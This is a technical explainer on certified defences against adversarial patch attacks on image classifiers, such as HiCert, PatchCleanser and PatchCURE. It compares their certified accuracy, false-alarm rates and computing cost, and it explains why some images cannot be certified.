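Under the one-mask rule, an image loses its certificate if the classifier mislabels even one of its 36 masked copies. HiCert (Zhou et al., 2025) can certify many of these images by also checking the classifier's confidence in the wrong labels. The defender chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and HiCert certifies a clean image if the classifier's confidence is below τ on every masked copy it mislabels.

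HiCert therefore needs a stricter alarm. It raises one if any masked copy disagrees with the label of the whole image, or agrees with a confidence below τ.

For the proof, take a certified image and any patched version that the classifier labels wrongly. Let *M* again be a mask that hides the patch. The copy under *M* is the same with or without the attack, so both its label and its confidence are out of the attacker's reach. There are three possibilities:

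- The copy has the correct label. It then disagrees with the wrong label of the attacked image, which causes an alarm.
- The copy has a wrong label that differs from the attacked image's label. This disagreement also causes an alarm.
- The copy has the same wrong label as the attacked image. The certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ, so the low confidence causes an alarm.

In the example of the 50 km/h sign, suppose the classifier labels one masked copy "100" with a confidence of 0.6, and τ is 0.8. The attacker places the patch in the area that this mask covers, and the classifier then labels the whole image and the other 35 copies "100" with a confidence of 0.99. The mask hides the patch, so the confidence for that copy stays at 0.6, below τ, and HiCert raises an alarm. If the confidence for that copy had been 0.95, HiCert would not have certified the image, and this attack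 could have succeeded.

HiCert also certifies images that the classifier mislabels even without a patch. The one-mask rule can almost never do this, because every masked copy would need the correct label even though the full image gets a wrong one. With τ at 0.8, HiCert certified about two thirds of the mislabelled ImageNet images. It raises an alarm on each of these certified images when they are clean, and no patch can prevent the alarm while the label stays wrong.

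Unlike HiCert, PatchGuard++ ignores masked copies with low confidence, which avoids alarms but leaves the image without a certificate. HiCert raises an alarm on the same images and certifies them. With the same network and τ at 0.8, both methods certified 42.4% of ImageNet photographs without an alarm. Another 39.6% were labelled correctly but had at least one low-confidence masked copy, whether that copy's label was right or wrong. HiCert certified these while raising an alarm.

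The next table gives Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet results for a 2% patch, with a masked autoencoder and 36 masks. Clean accuracy is 82.5% in every row, because they ignore alarms when computing it. The last column gives the share of mislabelled clean photographs that pass without an alarm.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Alarms on correctly labelled clean images | Correct label and no alarm, share of all images | Mislabelled images that pass |
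|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-mask rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 80.0% | 30.9% | 57.0% | 15.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% | 10.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% | 1.3% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that HiCert reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for ViP. HiCert achieves this only at τ = 0.9, where it raises an alarm on 83.4% of the clean photographs that the network labels correctly. The gap for ViP comes from its published figures. When Zhou and colleagues ran the one-mask rule on their own network, the gap was 13.2 points, perhaps partly because they blanked out pixels while ViP drops tokens.

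The tiny gap is therefore a poor measure of progress. At τ = 1, HiCert would raise an alarm on every image and certify all of them, and at τ = 0.9 it is already most of the way to that result. The results at lower thresholds are better evidence for the method. Moving from the one-mask rule to τ = 0.5 adds certificates for 12.3% of all photographs (8.6% that the network labels correctly and 3.7% that it mislabels), while 7.9% no longer get a correct label without an alarm. On clean images, 94.3% of the labels given without an alarm are correct, up from 91.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest τ = 0.8 for safety-critical uses and a smaller value where false alarms matter more.

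The results also depend on the network. At τ = 0.8, HiCert certified 70.1% of ImageNet with an ordinary vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet. The one-mask rule certified 64.9% and 55.9% with the same networks. HiCert's results were still about 12 and 7 points below the networks' clean accuracies of 81.7% and 80.4%.

Allowing for more kinds of patch mainly increases the number of alarms. With a total patch area of 1%, HiCert certified 82.0% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs against one square, 81.1% against one rectangle of any shape and 80.2% against two squares. The alarm rates on correctly labelled clean images were 47.1%, 55.6% and 61.2%, respectively.

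### When the attacker wants an alarm

An attacker can still cause alarms on an image with a detection certificate. Any patch that produces a wrong label on such an image triggers one, so ordinary attacks on undefended classifiers are enough to deny the user an answer. A recovery defence avoids this because it always returns a label, though it certifies fewer images.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies this kind of attack on systems that check a certificate for each input and use a fallback when the check fails. The certificates cover faint changes to all the pixels, not patches. The attacker tampers with the network's training so that a small visible mark on an image later makes certification fail. Adding 1% manipulated images to the training data lowered the share of certified predictions on marked images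 by up to 95 percentage points, with little effect on unmarked ones. An attacker who only wants to set off a patch detector may not need access to training.

Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into two groups. A simpler model, a fixed rule or a constant answer keeps the system running but makes its output less useful. Stopping, refusing access or asking a person protects the quality of the decisions but makes the system slower or unavailable. If *a* is the share of inputs that need the fallback, the average cost per input is

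c_total = c_model + *a* · c_fallback.

Human review can take about a thousand times as long as an automatic prediction. Suppose the defence takes 1 unit of time per image and a reviewer takes 1,000. The one-mask rule raises an alarm on 24.1% of all clean ImageNet photographs, including the mislabelled ones, so the average time per image is 242 units. An attacker who triggers an alarm on every image raises the average to 1,001 units, roughly four times as much. HiCert at τ = 0.9 raises an alarm on 86.1% of clean photographs and already averages 862 units, so an attacker could increase its average by only about 16%.

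The usual reply is that an alarm is better than a confident mistake. Huang and colleagues point out that recovery may be impossible when the patch hides the object, and that a driving assistant can hand over to the driver or act cautiously. Xiang and colleagues make the same suggestion for PatchGuard++. Zhou and colleagues compare frequent alarms to maintenance shutdowns at nuclear power plants, where operators accept interruptions for safety. Anyone who can put a patch on a road sign could also cover the sign, so some denial of service is possible with any defence.

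Whether detection is enough depends on the fallback. Handing control to the driver works only if the driver is paying attention and has time to react. Lorenz and colleagues describe stickers on traffic signs that force every passing self-driving car to hand over control, effectively disabling self-driving on that road. In a driverless car, the fallback might be to stop, which can itself be dangerous in fast traffic. Even without an attacker, an alarm on almost one in four correctly read signs would be hard to tolerate. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures in quick succession, because their method often gives different warnings for very similar images.

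Detection is better suited to checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system that recognises faces or objects and lets staff spend less time on those that don't set off an alarm. Someone who wears a patch to trigger the alarm only gets the inspection that everyone would have had without the system. A login system can likewise refuse the face and require another form of identification. These uses can tolerate alarms as long as there are enough staff or another way in. Lorenz and colleagues describe how this can fail in an app store, where attackers put a trigger into many apps at once, the human reviewers can't keep up, and legitimate updates have to wait.

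## What the guarantees cost in accuracy and computing time

Recovery defences never have to send an image to a human reviewer, but they are less accurate or slower than ordinary classifiers. Small receptive fields lower accuracy on clean images. Masking pixels preserves that accuracy but requires running the network dozens of times per image. PatchCURE, a defence from 2023, lets engineers choose a balance between accuracy and speed. Xiang and colleagues timed it and earlier defences on the same graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A4000.

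The table gives results on ImageNet against one square patch covering 2% of the image. A run is one pass of an image, a band or a masked copy through the network. The speeds and most of the accuracies come from the PatchCURE comparison. The figures for CertMask come from Lyu and colleagues, and those for MRCert and the voting half of CrossCert from Zhou and colleagues.

| Defence | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Runs to label a clean image | Images per second |
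|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | 49.5% | 7.1% | 1 | 181.5 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 2020 | 44.4% | 14.0% | 224, one per band | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard | 2020 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 1 | 177.4 |
| BagCert | 2021 | 45.3% | 22.7% | 1 | 181.4 |
| PatchCleanser, extra training images | 2021 | 83.9% | 62.1% | 36 or more | – |
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet images only | 2021 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 36 or more | 2.1 |
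| Smoothed ViT | 2022 | 73.2% | 38.2% | one per band | 0.8 |
| ECViT | 2022 | 78.6% | 41.7% | one per band | 2.3 |
| PatchCURE, fastest | 2023 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 1 | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, most certified | 2023 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 36 or more | 2.0 |
| CrossCert, voting half only | 2024 | 71.4% | 41.2% | one per band | – |
| CertMask | 2025 | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) | 1,176 | – |
| MRCert | 2026 | 81.3% | 39.5% | one per pair of masks | – |

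MRCert certifies fewer images than PatchCleanser because it is designed to give a stronger guarantee, which can also cover images that already carry a patch. Zhou and colleagues ran PatchCURE in the same tests and got 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy, within its published range.

### Better defences and better networks

Part of the progress in the table comes from stronger networks. Smoothed ViT uses the same vote as de-randomized smoothing but replaces the ResNet with a vision transformer, and certified accuracy rises from 14.0% to 38.2%. PatchCleanser certifies 53.0% of images with a ResNet and 62.1% with a transformer. Even with a ResNet, it is 27 points ahead of PatchGuard, mainly because it can use an ordinary network.

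Accuracy also depends on how the network is trained. In the PatchGuard tests of 2020, an undefended BagNet-17 labelled 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The same kind of network, trained with a newer method, reached 67.3% in the PatchCURE tests. Clean accuracy with a defence rose by the same 10.8 points, from 54.6% for PatchGuard to 65.4% for PatchCURE built on the newer network, so better training seems to explain that whole improvement. Certified accuracy rose from 26.0% to 44.1%, but PatchCURE also combines the features differently, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from training.

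A certified defence can lower accuracy on patched images if the network is unsuited to it. In Saxena and colleagues' tests on German traffic signs, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training labelled 76.6% of patched images correctly without a defence and 74.6% with PatchCleanser, because it often misclassified the masked copies. Training on masked signs removed this problem. It also raised a smaller convolutional network's certified accuracy from 1.7% to 53.5%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

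The best certified accuracy with a sound proof also comes from better training. Training with Saha and colleagues' greedy cutout raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against a 3% patch to 62.3%. These certificates also hold for a 2% patch, so the result is slightly better than any in the table except CertMask's.

CertMask's 75.5% is probably not a recovery result, because an attacker may be able to defeat its rule of returning a label that exactly *k* masked copies share. Lyu and colleagues' own tests add to the doubt. Their highest certified accuracy with a transformer against a 3% patch was 78.6%, at *k* = 1, where only one mask covers each patch. The rule is easiest to defeat there, because it cannot distinguish a single attacked copy labelled "fox" from the single clean copy labelled "dog". Using every mask six times also gave 78.6%, although the repeats add no information.

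Both results are consistent with a test that checks only whether every copy of the image with one mask gets the correct label. Passing this test is enough to certify detection, but not recovery. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues used it for a detection defence against a 2% patch and reported 74.3% certified accuracy, close to the 75.5% that CertMask claims for that patch size.

CertMask also needs more computation than its single round of masking suggests. Against a 32 × 32 patch, it uses 48 × 48 masks and covers each patch six times, three times horizontally and twice vertically. Lyu and colleagues' formula for the number of masks gives

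⌈3 × 224/16⌉ × ⌈2 × 224/16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176.

The mask is 16 pixels wider than the patch. PatchCleanser labels most clean images using 36 masked copies of each, and certifying an image takes only 666.

### Where the accuracy is lost

Most of PatchGuard's loss in clean accuracy comes from its small receptive field rather than from masking. According to Xiang and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. An undefended BagNet-17, which has a much smaller receptive field, labels 56.5% correctly, a drop of 19.6 points. Robust masking lowers accuracy by another 1.9 points, to 54.6%.

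PatchCleanser loses less clean accuracy than defences with small receptive fields because its network processes the whole image apart from the masked area. Its clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower than the undefended model's with a vision transformer, and 0.7 points lower with a ResNet. Its certified accuracy falls further, since the network must classify the image correctly under every pair of masks.

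For defences with small receptive fields, the best field size is a compromise. The next table shows how many features a 32 × 32 patch can affect in three BagNets, calculated with the window formula.

| Network | Pixels in each field | Features in the map | Features within reach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 81 | 729 | 25 | 3.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 289 | 676 | 36 | 5.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 1,089 | 576 | 64 | 11.1% |

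On ImageNette, PatchGuard certified the most images with BagNet-17. A 9-pixel receptive field often shows too little of an object to identify it, so in many images the correct class has no clear lead even before an attack. A 17-pixel field covers more than three times as many pixels, and the patch can affect only slightly more features. Widening the field to 33 pixels doubles the share of features the patch can affect. The patch can corrupt one window of features and the mask can remove another, so with BagNet-33 the true class may lose the evidence in 22% of the features.

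In the PatchCURE tests on ImageNet, certified accuracy fell as the receptive field widened past the size that maximises it. Widening BagNet's field from 17 to 33 pixels raised clean accuracy from 65.4% to 70.8% but lowered certified accuracy from 44.1% to 42.2%. Widening it again to 45 pixels raised clean accuracy only to 72.4% and lowered certified accuracy to 34.9%. This second step let the patch affect many more features.

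### Runs and measured times

PatchCleanser usually needs far fewer classifier runs to label an image than to certify it. On most clean images, the 36 masked copies all get the same label, and the defence stops there. If one copy disagrees, checking it takes up to 36 more runs. Certification takes 666 runs, 36 with one mask and 630 with two, unless it finds an error and stops early.

But the average is well above 36 runs. In the PatchCURE comparison, PatchCleanser used 1,205 billion arithmetic operations per image, equivalent to 68 runs of the transformer at 17.6 billion each. This suggests that nearly half of the computation goes into second rounds.

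An attacker can slow the defence by causing disagreements, since the worst-case number of runs grows with the square of the number of masks. Challenger masking limits this to 36 + 35 = 71 runs, because each comparison eliminates one copy.

In the PatchGuard paper, BagNet-17 took 12.1 milliseconds per image, while voting over bands took 387.9. The PatchCleanser paper gives these times for ImageNet, with one image processed at a time:

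| Defence | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 12.0 |
| BagCert | 14.0 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 44.2 |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 672.4 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 4,740.0 |

The two papers' times for band voting differ by a factor of twelve. Processing many bands at once instead of one after another could explain much of the difference, so these times are comparable only within one paper. Software also affects the times. PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet each run a BagNet once, but PatchGuard took 32 milliseconds longer in the earlier comparison, probably because it searches for the window to mask. In the later PatchCURE comparison, the two were almost equally fast.

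Using fewer masks saves time but makes each mask larger. Xiang and colleagues varied the number of PatchCleanser's masks from 36 down to 4 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Each image took 672.4 milliseconds with 36 masks and 78.8 milliseconds with 4. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

Certifying a whole test set takes much longer than labelling it. According to Zhou and colleagues, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 38 to 40 hours with PatchCleanser, or almost 3 seconds per image, and 34 hours with MRCert on one graphics card. Researchers certify a test set only to evaluate a defence, so this doesn't slow PatchCleanser in use.

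PatchCleanser labels 2.1 images per second, so it can't keep up with a camera that takes 30 frames a second. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames, or dividing the masked copies among several graphics cards. Using more cards reduces the delay but not the total computation.

### PatchCURE

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network again for every masked copy. PatchCURE runs the first part of the network only once and masks its output. The engineer splits an ordinary network after layer *k* and changes the front part so that its features have small receptive fields. The back part stays as it was and can combine information from the whole image. To label an image, PatchCURE works as follows:

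1. Run the front part once to get a feature map.
2. Blank out a region of the feature map and run only the back part to get a label. Do this for every mask in a covering set.
3. Apply PatchCleanser's double masking to these labels, with second masks on the feature map where needed.

The proof uses the window formula to find the largest region of features that a patch can change. For each possible location of this region, the mask set must contain a mask that covers it. With that mask applied, the feature map is the same with or without the patch, because the patch can't affect any other feature. The rest of PatchCleanser's proof then applies, with features in place of pixels. A clean image is certified if the back part gives the correct label under every pair of feature masks.

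This works only if the front part has small receptive fields, which an ordinary vision transformer lacks. Xiang and colleagues therefore restrict attention in the front part to fixed groups of neighbouring tokens. The image is divided into 14 × 14 tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. If each group is a vertical strip of 14 × 2 tokens, its features depend only on a 32-pixel-wide strip of the image. Using these groups hardly changes the undefended network's speed, which is 195.2 images per second compared with 191.7 for the original transformer, but it reduces clean accuracy from 83.7% to 79.4%.

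The transformer in these tests has 12 attention layers. If *k* is 12, the back part only averages the features and applies one linear layer, so running it dozens of times costs almost nothing. If *k* is 0, every masked copy goes through all 12 layers, as in PatchCleanser. Leaving out that last step, *n* masked copies cost about

*k*/12 + *n*(12 − *k*)/12

runs of the whole network. With 14 × 2 strips, a 32-pixel patch can reach two of the seven strips. Six masks, each two strips wide, are therefore enough. For *k* = 6 the formula gives 3.5 runs. The measured number of operations corresponds to 4.3, probably because some images need a second round.

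The next table shows the effect of moving the split with 14 × 2 strips.

| Split after layer | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |

Moving the split to an earlier layer raises both clean and certified accuracy, because more layers have access to the whole image. It also slows the network, because more layers have to be run again for every masked copy. The first steps slow it most. Moving the split from layer 12 to layer 9 cuts the speed by more than two thirds, while clean accuracy rises by 1.7 points and certified accuracy by 2.5 points.

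The shape of the groups has a larger effect on certified accuracy. The next table compares three shapes at both ends of the range.

| Tokens in a group | Features a 32 × 32 patch can reach | Clean, *k* = 12 | Certified, *k* = 12 | Images per second, *k* = 12 | Certified, *k* = 0 | Images per second, *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 16 of 196 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 | 61.6% | 2.0 |
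| 14 × 1 | 42 of 196 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| 14 × 2 | 56 of 196 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 47.8% | 19.7 |

At *k* = 12, certified accuracy again peaks at the middle field size. Each 2 × 2 group covers too little of the image, while the wide strips let the patch corrupt more features. At *k* = 0, the front part has no attention layers, so the groups only determine the shape of the masks. Certified accuracy is then highest with small square masks because they hide the least of the image, but it takes many more of them to cover every patch position.

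For engineers who want to certify more images at full speed, narrowing the strips is therefore a better first step than moving the split. At *k* = 12, narrow strips certify 47.1% of images at 182.0 images per second. Wide strips don't reach that percentage until the split moves to layer 6, where they process 34.4 images per second, although clean accuracy is then 5.5 points higher.

Xiang and colleagues say that PatchCURE achieves the best accuracy at every speed. This is true partly because they count PatchCleanser as PatchCURE with *k* = 0. In their comparison, PatchCleanser with fewer masks reaches 82.0% clean and 55.1% certified accuracy at 12.5 images per second. It is faster and certifies more images than PatchCURE with narrow strips and *k* = 0, and its clean accuracy is only half a point lower. PatchCURE's clearest advantage is at speeds close to those of an undefended network, where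 the best earlier defence was PatchGuard. PatchCURE improves on PatchGuard's clean accuracy by 17 to 24 points and its certified accuracy by 18 to 21 points, though some of the improvement comes from using a stronger transformer.

Extra computing time can also be used for a larger network. A transformer with 24 layers, wide strips and the split after its last layer reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second. These results are close to those of the 12-layer network split after layer 9, but the larger network needs more than twice as much memory.

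PatchCURE's fastest version, which uses wide strips, is the most sensitive to larger patches. A 64 × 64 patch can affect three of its seven strips, or 43% of the features, compared with 18% for 2 × 2 groups. PatchCleanser works best against large patches because it masks the pixels directly, before any layers can spread the patch's influence. It still certifies 46.1% of ImageNet photographs against a 64 × 64 patch.

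## Why some images cannot be certified

With greedy cutout, PatchCleanser certifies 62.3% of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 3% of the image. It mislabels another 18% even without a patch, and the remaining 20% have the right label but no certificate. A certificate may be missing for three reasons. An attack that fools the defence may exist. The image may be safe, but the proof may be too coarse to show it. Or a patch could make the image identical to a patched picture of something else, in which case no defence can protect both.

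A working patch proves that an uncertified image is vulnerable, but only a tighter proof can show that such an image is safe. Showing that no defence could work requires an argument about the images themselves that holds for any network.

### When patches make two images identical

The following argument is derived here from the threat model, not taken from a published paper. Suppose two images *x*₁ and *x*₂ have different correct labels and agree everywhere outside two regions *P*₁ and *P*₂, each small enough for a patch. Build a third picture *z* as follows:

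- outside both regions, use the pixels that the two images share
- in the part of *P*₁ outside *P*₂, use the pixels of *x*₂
- in the part of *P*₂ outside *P*₁, use the pixels of *x*₁
- where the regions overlap, use any pixels.

*z* differs from *x*₁ only inside *P*₁ and from *x*₂ only inside *P*₂, so an attacker can make it from either image with one patch. A classifier returns one label for *z*, which is wrong for at least one of the originals, so no recovery defence can certify both.

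The argument assumes that the defence must handle both images, that it receives only the pixels, and that a patched image keeps the correct label of its original. A map or a second camera could remove the conflict by supplying additional information.

It is hard to say how many test photographs are impossible to certify, because a defence must handle both images in a conflicting pair. Two separate photographs almost never match pixel for pixel over most of their area. If no two photographs in a test set conflict, a program that stored them all could recover every label by finding the stored photograph that matches the input everywhere outside one patch. Such a program would be useless on new photographs, where the conflicts come from scenes a camera might plausibly record. Zhou and colleagues consider it generally impractical to determine whether any defence could certify a given image, and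 they know of no dataset that records this.

Detection is easier because the defence can raise an alarm on *z*. Detection fails only if a single patch-sized region contains every difference between *x*₁ and *x*₂. The attacker can then turn *x*₁ into an exact copy of *x*₂. If the defence accepts the clean *x*₂ with its correct label, it also accepts the patched *x*₁ with the wrong one, and it cannot raise an alarm on the copy without raising one on the clean *x*₂. At most one of the two images can therefore have both a detection certificate and a correct answer without an alarm.

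This assumes that clean images must not raise alarms, a requirement that HiCert drops.

### The comparison with error-correcting codes

The same difference between detecting and correcting exists in codes for sending messages over a noisy line. If a sender uses only the code words 00 and 11 and one digit flips, the receiver gets 01 or 10 and detects the error, but can't tell which word was sent. With 000 and 111, the receiver can correct one flipped digit by majority, or detect up to two. Detecting up to *d* errors requires any two code words to differ in more than *d* places, and correcting them requires a difference in more than 2*d*. Clean images correspond to code words, and patches to errors.

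*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a similar result for attacks whose size is measured as a distance, such as faint changes to all the pixels. A detector that withstands changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 for one that raises no alarm and returns that input's label.

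The search always succeeds on an image that the detector protects, because the original image lies within the search radius and raises no alarm. Any input it finds is at most ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 gives a detector robust up to ε. Both constructions are usually far too slow to use, and both count an alarm on a clean image as an error.

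The result helps to judge claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detection defences, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied that classifiers far more robust than the best known at the time could exist. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. Certified defences against faint changes fit the theory much better. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier correctly classified 39% of images for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and a certified detector protected 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

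Tramèr points out that the proof doesn't cover patches, because patch size is not a distance. Two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one patch of twice the size. Although Tramèr doesn't take this step, the proof does work if one counts patches instead of pixels, because two successive one-patch changes alter at most two regions. The same construction therefore turns a detector that withstands two patches into a classifier that recovers the label from one, and the converse also holds.

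### Why recovery needs two masks

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. If two images with different correct labels differ only inside two patch-sized regions, some pair of masks hides all the differences and makes the masked copies identical. The network can't label both correctly, so at least one of the images can't be certified. The one-mask rule for detection has this problem only if a single mask hides all the differences.

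The second mask therefore reflects a constraint on any recovery defence, not just a weakness of PatchCleanser's proof. One mask represents the patch on the image in question, and the other represents a patch that could have been on a different image. A recovery defence has to distinguish the two images using only the pixels that neither mask covers.

To detect two patches, the one-mask rule would place two masks on each copy of an image and certify the image if the network labels every copy correctly. PatchCleanser uses the same condition to certify that it can recover the label from one patch.

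Recovery from *K* patches needs 2*K* masks on each copy, while detection needs *K*. Xiang and colleagues compared one patch with two on 500 test images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of the images against one patch covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 91.2% to 76.6%.

PatchCleanser's test can still reject images that the impossibility argument does not rule out. Its masks are larger than the patch, so they may hide a difference that no two patches could cover. An image also fails if the network misclassifies a masked copy that contains enough information for a better network to classify it correctly.

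### Two tests with road signs

Suppose a speed limit sign is 25 pixels wide in a camera picture and the threat model allows a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. A single patch can then change "30" to "80". If both limits are plausible on that road, no defence can recover both labels, and no detector can protect both pictures without raising an alarm on a clean one. Enlarging the sign doesn't help, because the patch grows with it.

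The conclusion depends on measuring the patch in camera pixels. A sticker one fifth as wide as the sign also looks smaller from a distance, and covers only about 5 of the sign's 25 pixels of width. A defender who crops the picture to the sign can size the masks in proportion to it, and may still certify the image if the digits remain legible.

For a nearby sign, the size of the part that distinguishes the labels matters more than the size of the whole sign. If digits are made of straight strokes, as on a digital clock, adding the upper left stroke to a 3 makes a 9, and adding the lower left stroke to the 9 makes an 8. If a patch can cover either stroke but not both, the attacker can add a stroke to "30" or remove one from "80". Both signs then become "90", so no defence can recover both labels.

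If there are no 90 limits where the system operates, detection can still protect both signs by raising an alarm on every "90". If 90 is a real limit there, the patched "30" looks exactly like a clean "90", so detection fails too unless the system accepts alarms on real "90" signs.

Zhou and colleagues found similar cases among the photographs that HiCert couldn't certify even with τ at 0.9. One shows a combination lock, which the network labels "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95 when a mask covers the dial. If a patch can replace the dial with plain metal, the result could pass for a genuine photograph of a padlock. But the mask is larger than the patch, so a patch might leave part of the dial visible. In that case the image may be safe even though HiCert can't certify it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future methods use the image content that the mask hides but the patch doesn't.

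Another photograph shows a flagpole beside a church. When a mask covers the flag, the network predicts "church" with a confidence of 0.96. Part of the problem is that the photograph contains both objects but can have only one label.

### How many uncertified images can be attacked

Zhou and colleagues compared detection certificates with the results of real attacks on 500 images from each of three datasets. They used square patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide on 224-pixel images. For each image and patch size, the attack started from 80 random patches and improved each one over 150 steps. A defence failed on an image if any of these 12,000 patched versions got a wrong label without an alarm.

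The next table shows the results for the one-mask rule. The first two rows come from the full test sets, with patches of 2% to 2.4%. The last row gives the defence's lowest failure rate on attacked images across the three patch sizes.

| | German traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled without a patch | 2.5% | 9.8% | 17.5% |
| Labelled correctly but not certified | 23.2% | 15.2% | 13.2% |
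| Defence failed under attack | 6.8% | 18.6% | over 25% |

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on most of the uncertified images, so only a small share of them can be robust images that the proof was too loose to certify. On the traffic signs, it succeeded on only about a quarter of the uncertified images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the theory behind masking defences applies better to complex datasets.

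The mislabelled images may be another explanation. They almost never get a certificate under the one-mask rule, and they are probably easier to attack, because the attacker only has to keep a wrong label and prevent an alarm. They make up more than half of the uncertified images on ImageNet but only about a tenth on the traffic signs. If the sample resembles the full set, the attack must also have succeeded on more than half of the correctly labelled ImageNet photographs without a certificate, even if it succeeded on every mislabelled one.

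The uncertified traffic signs that survived are not necessarily safe, because a better attack might succeed on more of them. The attack used the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the scores. But the defence raises an alarm unless every masked copy gets the same label as the whole image, and the attack didn't optimise for that.

Some images that cannot be certified may still be safe. The certificate assumes that the attacker can control the label of every masked copy that still shows part of the patch, but Zhou and colleagues note that the attacker may be unable to do this for a particular image. The gap between certificates and attack results generally widened as the patch grew from 32 to 96 pixels.

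HiCert withstood the attack on more than 80% of images for every dataset and patch size. In one ImageNet comparison, it withstood the attack on 94% of images with τ at 0.8, compared with 67.2% for the one-mask rule. HiCert raises more alarms, which stop some attacks that the one-mask rule misses, so the higher figure doesn't mean that its proof is tighter for the same alarm rule.

Recovery defences also show a larger gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on traffic signs. In the attacks on PatchCleanser described earlier, accuracy under attack was 6.3 points higher than certified accuracy on ImageNet. On German traffic signs, it was 25.7 points higher, even after training on masked images. Those attacks weren't tailored to the defence either, so both gaps may overstate how loose the proof is.

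### Larger patches

Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows, but much faster for some defences than for others. These are the results for recovery on ImageNet.

| Defence | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| De-randomized smoothing | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| BagCert | 27.8% | 22.7% | 18.0% |
| PatchGuard | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

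When the patch grows from 1% to 3% of the image, PatchGuard loses 39% of its certificates and PatchCleanser loses 11%. The window formula explains part of PatchGuard's loss, since the number of BagNet-17 features the patch can reach rises from 25 to 49. PatchCleanser's masks widen only from 56 to 69 pixels, which increases their area by about half, because much of their width covers the gaps between mask positions.

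Xiang and colleagues found that Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing could no longer certify any photographs against patches of 96 × 96 pixels. PatchCleanser still certified some at 112 × 112, with clean accuracy above 80%. At 192 × 192, its clean accuracy was 0.1%, no better than random guessing.

If the patch is a 192-pixel square, a better network could not restore most of the certificates. Two such squares in opposite corners of a 224-pixel image leave only two 32 × 32 corners uncovered, or 4% of the pixels. A defence that recovers the label would have to use those corners alone to tell apart every pair of plausible images. For detection, a single square in one corner leaves 27% of the pixels visible.

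Detection also declines more slowly in practice as patches grow. The relative declines that Zhou and colleagues report imply that the one-mask rule's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.7% for a 16 × 16 patch to about 47% for the largest, 112 × 112. PatchCleanser's was 20.5% at the largest size, although the networks differ. HiCert, with τ at 0.8, started at 82.1% and stayed above 73%.

On CIFAR-100 with an ordinary vision transformer, HiCert fell from 87.4% to about 55%, and the one-mask rule fell from 81.7% to about 41%. HiCert's slower decline may come with more false alarms, since larger masks tend to make more copies disagree or lose confidence.

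## What a certificate means for an input nobody has labelled

Published certified accuracies come from clean test photographs with known labels. A deployed camera takes pictures that have no labels, and any of them may already contain a patch. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues state that they don't aim to guarantee the label of "individual images in the wild". Their certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet is an estimate of how often the defence will withstand an attack, but a user can't tell for which pictures it will do so.

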